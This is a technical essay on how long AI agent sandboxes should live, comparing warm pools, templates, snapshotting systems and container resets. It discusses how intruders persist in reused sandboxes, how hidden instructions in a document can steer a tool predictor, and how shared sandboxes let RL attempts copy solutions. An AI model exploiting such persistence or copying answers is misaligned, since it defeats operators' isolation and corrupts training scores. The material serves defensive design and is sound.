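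In *When is a Sprite actually cold?* (2026), a thread on Fly.io's forum, a developer left several Sprites idle until the system reported them as cold. One woke after 13 hours and another after 28, each with its original process still running. According to a reply, most cold Sprites are only suspended, and they lose their memory if Fly.io moves them to another host, which can happen at any time. Pausing a Sprite therefore saves money but may or may not end its processes, so the agent can't rely on its own surviving and a reviewer can't assume an intruder's has stopped.

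Some work depends on memory. An analyst may have spent an hour loading and transforming a large dataset, or a debugger may be paused at a point that the program takes hours to reach. Suspending the whole machine is reasonable in these cases, as long as a maximum age applies.

Keeping files is also risky, because a kept copy of the malicious litellm package would launch its process again as soon as Python started. But an operator can choose which files to keep, for instance by carrying over the project's source code and reinstalling everything else from a list of approved versions. A saved memory image is restored whole, including whatever an intruder was running in it. Mackey's argument is therefore a good reason to preserve a project's files between sandboxes, but a much weaker reason to preserve the sandbox itself.

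### A procedure for choosing the lifetime

A designer can reach a decision in three steps, taken in this order:

1. Draw the boundary between tenants, and never let a sandbox cross it. The boundary doesn't always follow user accounts. A consultant who works for two competing clients has one account, but the clients' data belong to two tenants. The controller should take the tenant's identity from the login, never from text that the model produces, and include it in the sandbox's name.
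2. Choose the shortest lifetime whose lost state the controller can rebuild. Start with one tool call and list what the next call would need: files, packages, running processes, data in memory. If the controller can restore all of it in a time that users will accept, stop there. Otherwise try one run, then one session, then one tenant.
3. Set a maximum age and a maximum number of runs, and replace the sandbox when it reaches either. The age limits how long an intruder can stay, and the number of runs limits how much work the intruder can reach.

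The choice of whose runs a sandbox may serve comes first, because each new tenant brings credentials that an intruder could steal. Within one tenant, a designer can weigh setup time against the risk of reuse, and may sensibly accept more reuse where setup is slow and the runs all use the same keys.

The exposure formula from the previous section can help set the maximum number of runs. If one run in a thousand compromises its sandbox, and the designer wants compromises to affect no more than 0.5% of runs, a sandbox can serve about nine runs. Limits on runs and age are both useful because a busy sandbox will reach nine runs within an hour or two, while a quiet one may reach its maximum age after only two or three.

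### Short calculations for many customers

Suppose a company offers an assistant that writes and runs small Python calculations for 10,000 customers. Each customer is a separate tenant. Lambda's default reuse is unsuitable because it would run one customer's code where the previous customer's data may remain. No calculation needs anything from the one before it, so the controller can destroy the sandbox after each tool call.

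Reusing a sandbox for the same customer would save very little here. If a customer sends four calculations a day at random times, and an idle sandbox is kept for ten minutes, the chance that the next request arrives in time to reuse it is 1 − e^(−10/360), or about 3%. Real requests come in bursts, so the true chance would be higher. Customers who send dozens of calculations in a row might justify keeping a sandbox for a few minutes, but each customer would still need a separate one.

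An operator who wanted single-use environments on Lambda could turn on tenant isolation and send a new random tenant identifier with every request. AWS doesn't describe this use, and the cap on environments might make it impractical. Idle environments count towards the cap, so if each one remains for ten minutes, a cap of 2,500 allows only about four new environments a second. A service built for single use would fit better. So would the lightweight isolates that Varda and colleagues describe, if the operator can accept their weaker boundary.

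When a calculation takes several steps, such as loading a spreadsheet, checking its columns and drawing a chart, the sandbox should last for the whole run. Whether the calculation takes one step or several, the sandbox should serve at most one run. A maximum age of a minute or two gives the slowest legitimate calculation time to finish and stops programs that would otherwise loop forever.

### A week-long coding project for one team

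Suppose a team of developers runs a coding agent 100 times over a working week, always on the same repository and with the same keys. The team is the tenant. The agent needs the source code, the project's libraries, a test database and a running development server. The source code is in version control, an installation script can restore the libraries and the database, and the server only has to be restarted. The controller can therefore rebuild everything, and the remaining question is how often it should.

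If preparing a sandbox takes three minutes, preparing a new one for every run would take five hours over the week. Preparing one for every ten runs would take half an hour. At the earlier assumed rate of one compromise per thousand runs, compromises would affect about 0.55% of the work with ten runs per sandbox, and 4.9% with one sandbox for all 100 runs. Because the keys are the same throughout, an intruder who stays gains few new secrets. The greater danger is tampering, since each further run is another chance to alter code that the team will later ship.

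A reasonable choice is one sandbox per session, with a maximum of ten runs and eight hours. A Lambda MicroVM could enforce the eight-hour limit, and Anthropic's use of new virtual machines with a saved setup is nearly the same design. If a template reduces the three minutes to a few seconds, there is little reason to reuse a sandbox, and one per run becomes the better choice.

The team also needs a plan for runs still in progress at the eight-hour limit. If the controller allows each run an hour, it should start no new run in a sandbox more than seven hours old. Before Lambda ends a MicroVM, it calls a shutdown routine that can save unfinished work, but the routine runs inside the machine, where an intruder may have altered it. Saving the code to a branch after every run is safer, because the team can inspect the changes before anyone merges them.

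Two kinds of work should have their own sandbox. A test that takes 20 hours needs a longer maximum age, and it is better to run it on a separate machine with no credentials than to raise the limit for everything else. A run that publishes the software to customers needs a more powerful key than the others, so it should start in a sandbox that no earlier run has used.

### 64 training attempts from one starting state

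In reinforcement learning, a training program has a model attempt the same task many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Suppose a laboratory runs 64 attempts at once, each starting from the same repository with the same bug. All of them belong to one tenant, so they could share sandboxes without crossing the boundary between tenants.

They still need to be separate, because the scores mean little unless the attempts are independent. If an attempt reuses a sandbox in which another has already fixed the bug, it may find the finished solution on the disk. It could then score well by copying, and the training would reinforce copying. For pass@k tests, which measure whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, Turing likewise tells users not to attach several attempts to one sandbox, or to carry files, conversations or answers between them. For this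 workload the designer should treat every attempt as its own tenant and use 64 sandboxes that serve one run each.

The shared starting state makes this practical, because the laboratory installs the libraries once, saves a template and copies it 64 times. Anything that should differ between the attempts must be created after the copying. AWS warns that identifiers, secrets and network connections created while building a MicroVM image appear in every machine that starts from it, and recommends creating them in a routine that runs at startup. Random-number seeds should also be set after the copying, since copies with identical seeds may make identical "random" choices.

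The maximum age here is the time limit for an attempt, perhaps 30 minutes, which also stops one stuck attempt from delaying the whole batch. When an attempt ends, the controller copies out the result, scores it in a different sandbox so that the attempt can't interfere with the scoring, and destroys the original. Suspending finished sandboxes in case someone needs them later would use up capacity, because AWS counts suspended MicroVMs towards an account's memory quota. Fly.io also offers its machines for this kind of work. Its *Computers for agents, from sandboxes to production* suggests saving the attempts that work and throwing away the rest, which is closer to the usual practice with disposable sandboxes.

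## Starting fresh sandboxes fast enough

How often an operator can replace a sandbox depends largely on how long the next one takes to prepare, as with the coding team's three-minute setup. The operator can shorten the wait by starting sandboxes in advance, predicting which one an agent will need next, or copying one that is already running.

### The parts of a cold start

In a cold start, the host creates the container or virtual machine and sets up its file system, which can mean downloading and unpacking an image. It then adds the packages and the user's files. Finally, the language runtime and any services start, and the controller waits until they respond.

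Creating the virtual machine is often the quickest part of starting a sandbox. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across a cluster of machines, in units called pods. *Firecracker Sandbox*, an example configuration it provides for running agents, has a microVM that boots in roughly 125 milliseconds, but Kubernetes (2026) puts the overhead of starting a new pod at about a second. *SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) measured 32 sandboxes that each contained a working tool, such as a browser or a database. Most took two to four seconds to start, and the heaviest took about 20. A faster virtual machine wouldn't remove all of this delay, because the agent also has to connect to the tool and find out what it offers.

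Restarting software can take much longer than copying its files. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed a simple method of returning an agent to an earlier point, which copies the files, restarts the agent's process and repeats its earlier actions. This took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took only 4% of that time, so a faster disk would have saved about half a second. Restarting the process and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the actions took the rest. Restoring a saved virtual machine avoids most of this work, but the agent's process doesn't respond as soon as the machine resumes. Using E2B's software on their own server, Dong and colleagues measured an average restore time of 424.7 milliseconds, 61% of which was spent waiting for the process to respond.

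### When the delay matters

If starting a sandbox takes c seconds and the work in it takes w seconds, the start accounts for c/(c + w) of the total time. A restore of 425 milliseconds and two slower starts compare as follows:

| Time to start | 2-second call | 1-minute run | 10-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.425 seconds | 18% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 3 seconds | 60% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 minutes | 99% | 75% | 23% |

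For a ten-minute run in a single sandbox, an operator gains almost nothing by starting it in less than 425 milliseconds. But if those ten minutes consist of 60 tool calls, each in a new sandbox, the restores add 25.5 seconds, or about 4% of the total. At three seconds per start, they add three minutes. An operator should therefore multiply the delay by the number of starts per run before deciding that it is too small to matter.

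The delay also matters more when a person is waiting. According to Kubernetes, a one-second start is acceptable for a new version of an ordinary service but breaks the continuity of an interaction when an agent wakes after being idle. Part of the delay can overlap with the model's work. If the controller starts the sandbox as soon as the user's request arrives, and the model takes four seconds to produce its first command, a three-second start adds nothing to the wait, while a 20-second start adds 16 seconds.

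### Single-use and recycled pools

With a single-use pool, the controller prepares sandboxes before requests arrive. When a run needs one, the controller takes a ready sandbox, adds the tenant's files and starts preparing a replacement from the template. The user gets a sandbox almost immediately, although preparing each one still takes as much work as a cold start.

A pool of unused sandboxes started in advance keeps the security of a fresh sandbox because no agent has worked in any of them. Even after a sandbox has waited an hour in the pool, no agent has had a chance to install a bad package or read a hostile file in it. Reusing sandboxes between runs loses this protection unless a reset removes what earlier runs left behind, which research systems such as Groundhog and REWIND attempt.

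Recycling sandboxes can save substantial preparation work. At five requests a second and eight seconds of preparation per sandbox, a single-use pool has an average of 40 sandboxes in preparation. If each sandbox served 100 runs, the average would be 0.4. Recycling also increases exposure, so an operator should first check whether a faster template would save most of this capacity.

Before handover, a sandbox waiting in a single-use pool should contain no tenant's files or credentials, because it hasn't been assigned to a tenant yet. It should also refuse connections from other sandboxes, or a compromised one could break into it before its first legitimate run. If a user cancels after the controller has loaded their files, the sandbox must not go back into the pool, even though no agent has run in it.

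### How many sandboxes to keep ready

The average number of sandboxes being prepared is the request rate multiplied by the preparation time. At five requests a second and eight seconds of preparation, that is 40. A pool of 40, counting both ready sandboxes and those being prepared, would therefore have none ready on average.

To size the margin, suppose requests arrive independently at random and the controller starts a replacement as soon as it hands over a sandbox. The number in preparation then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 6.3. A request has to wait whenever the number in preparation has reached the size of the pool:

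| Size of the pool | Sandboxes ready on average | Requests that have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 52% |
| 50 | 10 | 7% |
| 60 | 20 | 0.2% |

About 60 sandboxes are therefore enough for ordinary bursts. A useful rule is to take the average number in preparation and add three times its square root. The margin becomes a smaller share of the pool as the pool grows, so an operator with ten times the traffic would need about 460 sandboxes, not 600.

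The same effect means that offering many templates requires more sandboxes in total. If the five requests a second are spread evenly over ten templates, each template has four sandboxes in preparation on average and needs a pool of about ten, which makes about 100 in all. Operators can avoid some of these extra sandboxes by keeping one general template and making small changes after the handover. It may not be worth keeping a pool for rarely used templates.

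In practice, requests for sandboxes often arrive together. When a laboratory launches 64 training attempts at once, a pool with 20 ready sandboxes leaves 44 attempts waiting for up to eight seconds. The laboratory knows when it will launch them, so it can enlarge the pool shortly before, or copy all 64 sandboxes from one template.

The formula also assumes that a preparation takes eight seconds however many others are in progress. Starting many sandboxes at once can slow them all down, because they compete for the same disk and network. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) varied how many sandboxes a small virtual machine could start, stop or restore at the same time. Total completion time was shortest with a limit of two, and higher limits lengthened it and eventually caused timeouts. An operator should therefore measure preparation time under load. If 40 simultaneous preparations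 stretch it from eight seconds to 12, the average number in preparation rises to 60, and the pool that seemed comfortably large is too small.

### The Kubernetes warm pool

Agent Sandbox, an extension of Kubernetes, provides a pool of this kind. An administrator writes a SandboxTemplate that describes the container, its resources and its network rules. A SandboxWarmPool keeps a chosen number of sandboxes running from that template. An application then creates a SandboxClaim to take over one of the waiting sandboxes. According to the project, the assignment takes milliseconds. *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, an unofficial set of notes, reports 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, with 90% of assignments complete within 200 milliseconds. An operator should test these figures before planning around them.

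The microVM example keeps two sandboxes warm. If a replacement takes one second to prepare and a request arrives every seven seconds on average, about 1% of requests would have to wait. A pool this small suits a demonstration or a small team, but not the service with five requests a second.

According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, a claim that adds environment variables or its own storage volumes always gets a cold start, because the sandboxes waiting in the warm pool don't have them. An application that passes each tenant's settings as environment variables would pay for the pool and never use it. It can instead send the settings to the sandbox after the handover.

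Each sandbox in the pool serves only one claim, and the controller deletes it when the claim expires. But a claim can cover many runs. If an application keeps a claim open for a week and sends it a hundred runs, they all share a sandbox. Claims have no expiry time by default, so an operator who wants a maximum age has to set one.

Other defaults are more cautious. Kubernetes doesn't give a sandbox made from a template a token for calling the cluster's control interface unless the administrator asks for it. Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* also includes a hardened template that uses gVisor and blocks outgoing connections except domain name lookups, but administrators have to choose it themselves.

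### Preparing a sandbox while the model is still generating

A pool uses memory for every waiting sandbox, and the total becomes large when agents use dozens of different tools. Zhang, Wo and colleagues built SpecBox, which starts only the sandboxes that an agent will probably need. It predicts these while the model is still generating its next action.

SpecBox uses two programs that read the model's output as it appears. The first looks for words associated with particular tools and requests a sandbox after two matches. The second compares the text with descriptions of the tools, which usually takes longer but can recognise a request in unfamiliar wording. SpecBox acts on whichever program identifies a likely tool first. In a test, this gave an average wait of 124 milliseconds, with a cold start in 5% of cases. Waiting for both programs to agree avoided cold starts but raised the average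 wait to 394 milliseconds.

SpecBox also predicts which tool will follow the current one, based on how often one tool has followed another in past runs. For example, past runs may show that agents tend to read a document after searching for papers. If a slow-starting sandbox has at least a 60% chance of being needed next, SpecBox starts it while the current tool is still running. By the tenth turn of a conversation, predicting the next tool had reduced the average wait from 583 milliseconds to 97.

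Zhang, Wo and colleagues evaluated the whole SpecBox system on 200 recorded agent sessions with 32 tools, all on one server. They compared it with starting every sandbox on demand and with keeping every sandbox permanently ready. At 20 requests a second, the 99th-percentile time for a whole session was 88.7 seconds with SpecBox and 257.2 seconds on demand, a 2.9-fold improvement. SpecBox also reuses the results of similar tool calls and moves large files through shared memory, so not all of the improvement came from starting sandboxes earlier.

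The paper reports that SpecBox's peak memory use was 45.9% below that of permanently ready sandboxes, but the peaks it gives, 49.4 and 80.6 GiB, imply a reduction of about 39%. Starting sandboxes on demand used 40.4 GiB, so predicting when they would be needed used about 9 GiB more. That extra memory is still worth using for an operator whose users are waiting.

SpecBox's threat model excludes malicious agents, but hidden instructions can influence the text that SpecBox reads. A hostile document could make the model mention many tools, causing SpecBox to start many unnecessary sandboxes. A limit on preparations per run would contain this. SpecBox discards prepared sandboxes that go unused, and it takes no action with outside effects before the agent commits to the call. Operators should also withhold credentials until then. If tenants share the results that SpecBox stores for reuse, one tenant's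 compromised tool could supply another tenant's answer, even though they use separate sandboxes.

### Copying from a template with DeltaBox

Copying a sandbox that is already running skips most stages of a cold start, since the packages are installed and the language runtime is in memory. The usual method saves the whole virtual machine and restores it for each copy. DeltaBox copies less, because two copies of a sandbox differ only in what each has changed.

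DeltaBox stores files in layers. The lower layers are read-only and hold the starting state. A writable layer on top receives every change, so editing a file changes a copy and leaves the original intact. To save a state, DeltaBox makes the top layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer above it. To restore a saved state, it switches back to the earlier set of layers and adds a new writable one.

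DeltaBox copies the running process differently, using fork, a standard operating-system call that duplicates a process. When the agent has finished an action and nothing is in progress, DeltaBox forks the process and keeps the duplicate frozen. To start a copy, it forks the frozen process and lets the new one continue from the same point. A fork is quick because it copies only the tables that record where memory is. The two processes share the memory itself until one of them writes to a page, and then the system copies that page.

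Frozen processes take up memory, so DeltaBox may have to remove some of them. It also writes an image of each process to disk, in the background, while the agent waits for the model. If DeltaBox has removed a frozen process, it rebuilds the process from this image, loading memory only as needed. It also uses the image when the agent has several threads or child processes, because a simple fork would lose the other threads.

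In either case, DeltaBox restores the files and the process together. If it restored only one, the process's memory could reflect edits that are no longer in the files, or the files could contain edits made after the point to which the process was restored.

Dong and colleagues measured these operations on recorded coding tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent used tree search, trying several continuations and often returning to an earlier point. Each search averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores.

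| System | What it restores | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a frozen process | A process and its files | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, from the saved image | A process and its files | 9.29 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | A whole virtual machine | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox, on the same server | A whole virtual machine | 643.9 ms |

The difference is large, but DeltaBox does less work in the measured time. Its virtual machine is already running when the 1.86 milliseconds begin, while E2B and CubeSandbox resume a complete virtual machine and wait for the agent inside it to respond. DeltaBox's time therefore doesn't apply to an operator who needs a new virtual machine for each tenant.

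In tree search, saving and restoring sandbox state took 41.5% of total execution time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1–2% with DeltaBox. Much of the difference comes from saving, which stops the agent for about a second in E2B and CubeSandbox, whereas DeltaBox saves while the model is generating. An ordinary coding run that starts once and never returns to an earlier state would gain little from DeltaBox.

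Reinforcement learning benefits from the same method, because a laboratory often wants many copies of one starting state. DeltaBox made up to 64 copies from a frozen process at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, so even at the slowest rate, 64 copies take about a third of a second. When every copy also had to read back and check the 64 MiB of memory it inherited, DeltaBox was 10 to 25 times faster than E2B and CubeSandbox. Dong and colleagues used these times and separate measurements of training to calculate that graphics processors would be busy for 95–97% of a training step with DeltaBox, compared with 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. These percentages apply to training that waits for all the sandboxes before it begins. A system that prepares the next batch in the background would leave the processors idle for less time.

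DeltaBox's speed comes with weaker separation between copies. Each copy has its own process and writable layer, but all copies share one virtual machine and its kernel. They also share files outside the task's repository, and DeltaBox neither saves nor restores those files. Two training attempts could therefore exchange a solution through a shared folder, and malware there would survive a return to an earlier state. Different tenants need separate virtual machines, so DeltaBox suits only copies that belong to one tenant, and only if the operator also stops them from writing outside the repository.

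DeltaBox can also freeze a process partway through the agent's work. Every copy then includes whatever the agent had installed by that point, a problem with any checkpoint made after untrusted work.

### When to remove an idle sandbox

An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and its sandbox keeps holding memory while it waits. In one recorded coding run, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues saw memory use rise by 469 MB during an action and settle at about 150 MB afterwards, while the processor did almost nothing. Twenty such sandboxes would together hold about 3 GB between actions.

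To test whether keeping sandboxes between actions is worthwhile, the researchers replayed the same recorded runs under different rules for what happens between actions. With a single run on the machine, keeping the sandbox was faster because nothing had to be rebuilt. With 20 runs at once, that advantage disappeared because the idle sandboxes filled the memory and slowed everything down. Removing the sandboxes added some time in both cases but was much less sensitive to the number of runs.

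TenonAgent, the system they built in response, adapts to the memory available. While there is plenty, it normally keeps idle sandboxes. As memory runs short, it removes those that it can safely rebuild, starting with the largest. Before removing one between two actions, it checks four conditions:

- The controller, not the sandbox, holds the conversation and the progress of the task.
- The next action will run as a new process and needs no open shell, background service or network connection from an earlier one.
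- Everything that later actions need from disk is in designated folders that the controller can save.
- The last action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the result.

The controller then stops sending new actions, copies the designated folders to durable storage and writes a record of how to rebuild the sandbox. It destroys nothing until that record is safely stored. If a check or a copy fails, it keeps the sandbox. When the agent is ready for its next action, the controller creates a new sandbox from the base image, then restores and checks the saved files. It doesn't repeat the earlier actions.

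Common agents often meet these conditions. In live tests, 93.4% of the points between actions qualified on coding tasks, and all of them did on scientific data analysis. The tests used a simple agent framework, and agents that rely on a persistent shell or a development server would qualify less often. The total overhead reported in the paper works out to about two seconds per removal and rebuild on the coding tasks and just over four on the scientific ones.

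Removing idle sandboxes saved time overall when memory was short. In a test with 8 GB of memory, the complete system finished its batch in 1,276 seconds, and no run failed for lack of memory. When the researchers kept every idle sandbox and changed nothing else, the batch took 1,845 seconds and the median run took more than twice as long.

These results affect the choice between one sandbox per tool call and one per run. The earlier estimate of 30 seconds to restore a sandbox made one per call look impractical for coding. At two seconds, restoring sandboxes would add two minutes to a run of 60 calls, which some operators of sensitive work might accept. TenonAgent itself doesn't guarantee a new sandbox for each call, because on a quiet machine nothing triggers removal and a sandbox can last for the whole run.

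TenonAgent's safeguards against losing work can also help an intruder. The background process from the litellm example would still be running after the installation ended, which fails the fourth condition, so TenonAgent would keep the sandbox. An operator who wants to limit a compromise by removing sandboxes needs an additional rule, such as ending unexpected processes or destroying every sandbox at its maximum age, even if it fails a condition. The operator also needs to inspect the saved folders, like any files carried into a new sandbox.

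An alternative is to keep the sandbox but move its memory to disk while it waits. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and restores the memory before the next tool call. Combined with careful scheduling, this completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as reserving fixed resources for every sandbox. It also works for agents with running services, which TenonAgent can't remove. But like pausing a sandbox, it also preserves an intruder's process.

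### What every copy inherits from its template

A template saves time by reusing the results of earlier work, but some of those results should be different in every sandbox. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes three problems with copying a saved virtual machine: secrets in memory are written to storage, values that should be unique appear in every copy, and network connections are no longer valid.

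The identical random choices that could spoil the training attempts arise because a program usually fills its random-number generator with unpredictable data when it starts, and a template saved after that point copies the generator's state. Two sandboxes might also generate the same identifier for different requests, so that one overwrites the other's results. The effects are worse in cryptography, where many encryption methods require a number that never repeats under the same key. Two sandboxes that share both the key and the number can expose the messages they encrypt.

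Giving the kernel fresh random data after a restore helps only partly. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) notes that random-number libraries inside a program may remain vulnerable, because they keep their own state and may not get new data from the kernel. It is safest to save the template before such programs start. If that would make each start too slow, a startup routine like the one AWS recommends has to reset the known generators. A forked process also needs its generators reset, because it inherits the original's memory.

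The same study points out that copies also share a memory layout. Operating systems normally place a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, which makes some attacks harder. An attacker who learns the addresses in one sandbox could use them against every other copy of the template. The study suggests making a new template at intervals, or rearranging the memory while restoring it. Replacing the template regularly limits how long a discovered layout is useful, but copies of the same template still share that layout.

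Copying network connections is a problem because each connection is meant for a single client. If 64 copies each try to use the same encrypted connection, most of them will fail, and with some protocols the other end may accept an old message twice. The copies therefore need to open new connections, which adds to the restore time. DeltaBox avoids this for its model requests by keeping those connections in a separate process that it doesn't copy.

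A secret in the template is copied into every sandbox made from it. If an administrator uses an access token to download the company's private packages while preparing the template, the token may remain in a configuration file, in the command history or in the memory of a program that used it. Any agent working in a copy could then find it, whichever tenant the agent serves. A single-use pool doesn't help, because the token was there before the first run. Deleting the file isn't enough if the saved image includes memory or older file layers. The administrator should use a token that can only read those packages, revoke it once the template is finished, and start a copy to search for leftover secrets before releasing the template.

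A new sandbox made from a month-old template also has last month's security bugs, and an attacker who knows one of them can use it in every sandbox made from that template. Replacing the template doesn't by itself replace the sandboxes already waiting in a pool. In Kubernetes, the Recreate setting deletes and replaces outdated, unclaimed sandboxes when the template changes, while OnReplenish keeps them until someone claims them. Under OnReplenish, a pool of 20 ready sandboxes that gets five requests a second would use up the old ones in about four seconds. At two requests a day, the last would remain for ten days, so Recreate is better for pools with few requests. Neither setting replaces a sandbox that is already in use, which has to reach its own maximum age first.

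Frequent rebuilding also carries a risk, because each rebuild may download new, malicious versions of packages. A template built on 24 March 2026, for instance, could have picked up the malicious litellm release. Operators can reduce this risk by pinning every package to a specific version and waiting a few days before adopting new versions, except for urgent security fixes. They should also record which template each sandbox came from, so that when a package turns out to be malicious, they can tell which sandboxes to destroy and which runs may have exposed their credentials.

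## What a reused sandbox keeps from earlier runs, and how to reset it

Even with templates and pools, some operators will find a new sandbox for every run too slow or too expensive. Those who reuse sandboxes need to remove whatever the previous run left behind. Serverless platforms have dealt with this problem for years because they keep containers warm between requests, and researchers have built systems that clean a container within milliseconds. Those systems were designed for short, self-contained functions, while a coding agent may work for an hour and start dozens of programs.

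### Memory, processes and files

A reused container keeps state from earlier runs in its memory, running processes and files, according to *A Secure, Fast, and Resource-Efficient Serverless Platform with Function REWIND* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

A process that serves several runs, such as a Python interpreter left open between tool calls, can keep data in memory from one run to the next. *Groundhog* (Alzayat, Mace and colleagues, 2023) describes how this data can leak without an attacker. A bug makes the process keep some of the data from Alice's request, and that data turns up in its answer to Bob. Memory-safe languages don't rule this out, because their programs can still contain logical errors, and Python libraries such as NumPy rely on code written in C or C++. If the process keeps Alice's credentials, a later request may also use them to do something Bob isn't allowed to do.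 Hostile code can also alter a function in the interpreter so that every later calculation gives a wrong result.

A process that outlives its run, like the one in the litellm example, can spy on and tamper with the next run while it is in progress. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, Lambda freezes an environment once the work is complete and no events are pending. A frozen process continues when the environment resumes for the next request, so it runs while another user's data is there to read.

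Ordinary programs often leave files behind. To test their system, Song and colleagues wrote a small function that adds the user's name to a temporary file and then returns the whole file. In a reused container, each user would receive the names of all earlier users.

Files can also change what a later run does. *Secure use*, an unofficial copy of the security guide for GitHub's build service, gives the example of a build job that writes to a shared directory that a later job reads from. For a coding agent, the risky files include installed packages, shell settings and scripts that the version-control system runs automatically. Files can also contain credentials. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that when a build script refers to a secret directly, the service saves the generated script, including the secret, to the machine's disk.

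A reset has to clear all three places together. If it ended only the litellm package's process, the package would restart it, and a surviving process could write a deleted package back.

### Intruders in warm serverless environments

Krug and Jones warned of the danger of warm environments in 2017, and a Unit 42 study later demonstrated it on Lambda. The study used the example of a function that checks incoming data and writes it to a database. The function can write to the database but not read from it, so an intruder can't retrieve the records already stored, but new records still pass through the function.

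Lambda ran the customer's code in the same process that fetched requests, so an intruder who took over the code could also take over the fetching. The intruder then saw every later request sent to that environment, while the function kept answering its users. The intruder couldn't see requests sent to other environments without compromising those too. Unit 42 doesn't consider this a vulnerability in AWS, because customers are responsible for the security of their own code. Unit 42 also expects that most ways of separating the customer's code from the fetching process would make Lambda slower.

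The developers of the build service that Praetorian tested expected hostile code. They gave the function very few permissions in their cloud account, and the only valuable secret in each request was the GitHub token of the user who had started the build. They reasoned that an attacker who submitted a malicious project would find only the attacker's own token. But an intruder could stay in the function during later users' requests and get their tokens, each of which gave read and write access to all of its owner's repositories.

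Praetorian found a second way to steal tokens, which a new sandbox for every build wouldn't have prevented. Anyone on GitHub could propose a change to a user's repository, and the service would build the stranger's code with the owner's token in the request. The hostile code and the token were in the same run, so cleaning up afterwards would have been too late. Praetorian recommended that the service stop building such proposals, block the build's access to the request data and restrict outgoing connections.

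AWS tells developers not to keep user data, or anything else with security implications, in the execution environment. It also encourages them to reuse database connections and cache unchanging files there to save time. Developers can follow both pieces of advice if they keep user data separate from everything else. But this relies on developers writing the code correctly, so it helps against accidental leaks but not against an intruder who controls the code.

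AWS also suggests creating separate functions for data that must not mix. Alzayat and colleagues object that this duplicates code and doesn't scale to a service with many users who don't trust each other. Lambda's tenant isolation mode has since removed the need for duplicate functions, though it still reuses environments within each tenant.

### Build machines that serve many jobs

Software build systems have the same problem, and their work is closer to a coding agent's because they download packages, compile code and run tests. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, a machine that runs these jobs is called a runner. GitHub provides most runners itself and deletes each one after a single job. An organisation can also use its own machines, called self-hosted runners, which may run many jobs without being reset.

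GitHub, quoted by the technology news site DevClass, warns that untrusted jobs on self-hosted runners are a significant risk, "especially if your machine persists its environment between jobs". OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* adds that these runners usually have access to internal networks and may hold cached credentials, so an attacker could use one for lasting remote access.

The risk is greatest for public projects, because anyone can propose a change and testing the change means running it. GitHub and OWASP advise against self-hosted runners for public repositories. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, used them anyway, and DevClass reports that two researchers, Stawinski and Adnan Khan, developed an attack on its repository that exploited this. The attack was a demonstration, so it is evidence of the weakness but not of harm to PyTorch's users.

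In September 2021, GitHub (2021) introduced self-hosted runners that accept only one job. GitHub automatically removes the runner from its list of available machines after the job, and the operator can then clean or delete the machine. GitHub can also guarantee that a single-job runner won't receive another job while the operator is shutting it down, which it can't always guarantee for a long-lived runner. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* now recommends single-job runners for systems that add and remove machines automatically, and says they help limit the exposure of earlier jobs' data and the risk that a compromised runner receives new work.

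GitHub's guarantee covers only the assignment of jobs, and the operator still has to provide a clean machine. If a script registers the same machine again after every job, each job gets a newly registered runner, but the old files and processes are still on the machine. An operator of agents can make the same mistake by giving each run a new session identifier but reusing the container. A reviewer should therefore check what happens to the machine between runs, as well as whether its identifier changes. Charmhub's *How to comply with security requirements* documents a stricter arrangement, in which management software gives each runner its own single-use virtual machine.

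Single-job runners also don't protect the job that is already running. GitHub creates an access token for each job, and the token expires when the job ends. But *Compromised runners* warns that an automated attack can steal and use the token within fractions of a second.

### A forked process for each request

The fork call that DeltaBox uses to duplicate a process is also a simple way to avoid residue in memory. A program loads the language runtime and its libraries once, then forks a copy of itself for each request. The copy handles the request and exits, which discards its memory. The original process never runs the user's code, so it can make a clean copy for the next request.

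A forked process keeps only one thread, but the runtimes of languages such as JavaScript normally use several. The first write to each shared page also interrupts the program while the kernel copies the page, and this happens again for every request. Song and colleagues tested five short functions and found that forking made them take 12% longer on average than in an ordinary reused container.

Forking doesn't clean up files either, and any background program a copy started can keep running after the copy exits. Forking therefore suits a calculation that uses one thread, writes no files and starts no other programs.

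### Groundhog

Alzayat and colleagues built Groundhog to avoid the limits of fork. It uses the same process for every request and reverses the changes that each request makes to its memory:

1. A manager process starts the function in a separate process with fewer privileges. All requests and answers go through the manager.
2. The manager sends the function a made-up request that contains no user's data. This makes the language runtime load libraries that it would otherwise load during the first real request.
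3. The manager pauses the function's process and saves the contents and layout of its memory, along with the processor state of every thread.
4. While the function handles a real request, the Linux kernel marks each page of memory that the function changes. A page is usually 4 KB.
5. Once the manager has passed on the answer, it pauses the process again. It removes memory regions that the request added and brings back those it removed. It then copies the saved contents over the marked pages, restores the threads and clears the marks.
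6. Only then does the manager pass on the next request.

The method is fast because most requests change little memory. Alzayat and colleagues tested 58 functions written in Python, C and JavaScript, including web pages, image processing and matrix calculations. The median function changed 3.3% of its memory during a request. Restoring that memory took 3.7 milliseconds at the median and 13 milliseconds at the 90th percentile.

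| Cost compared with reuse without a reset | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Added time per request | 1.5% | 7% |
| Lost throughput under constant load | 2.5% | 49.6% |

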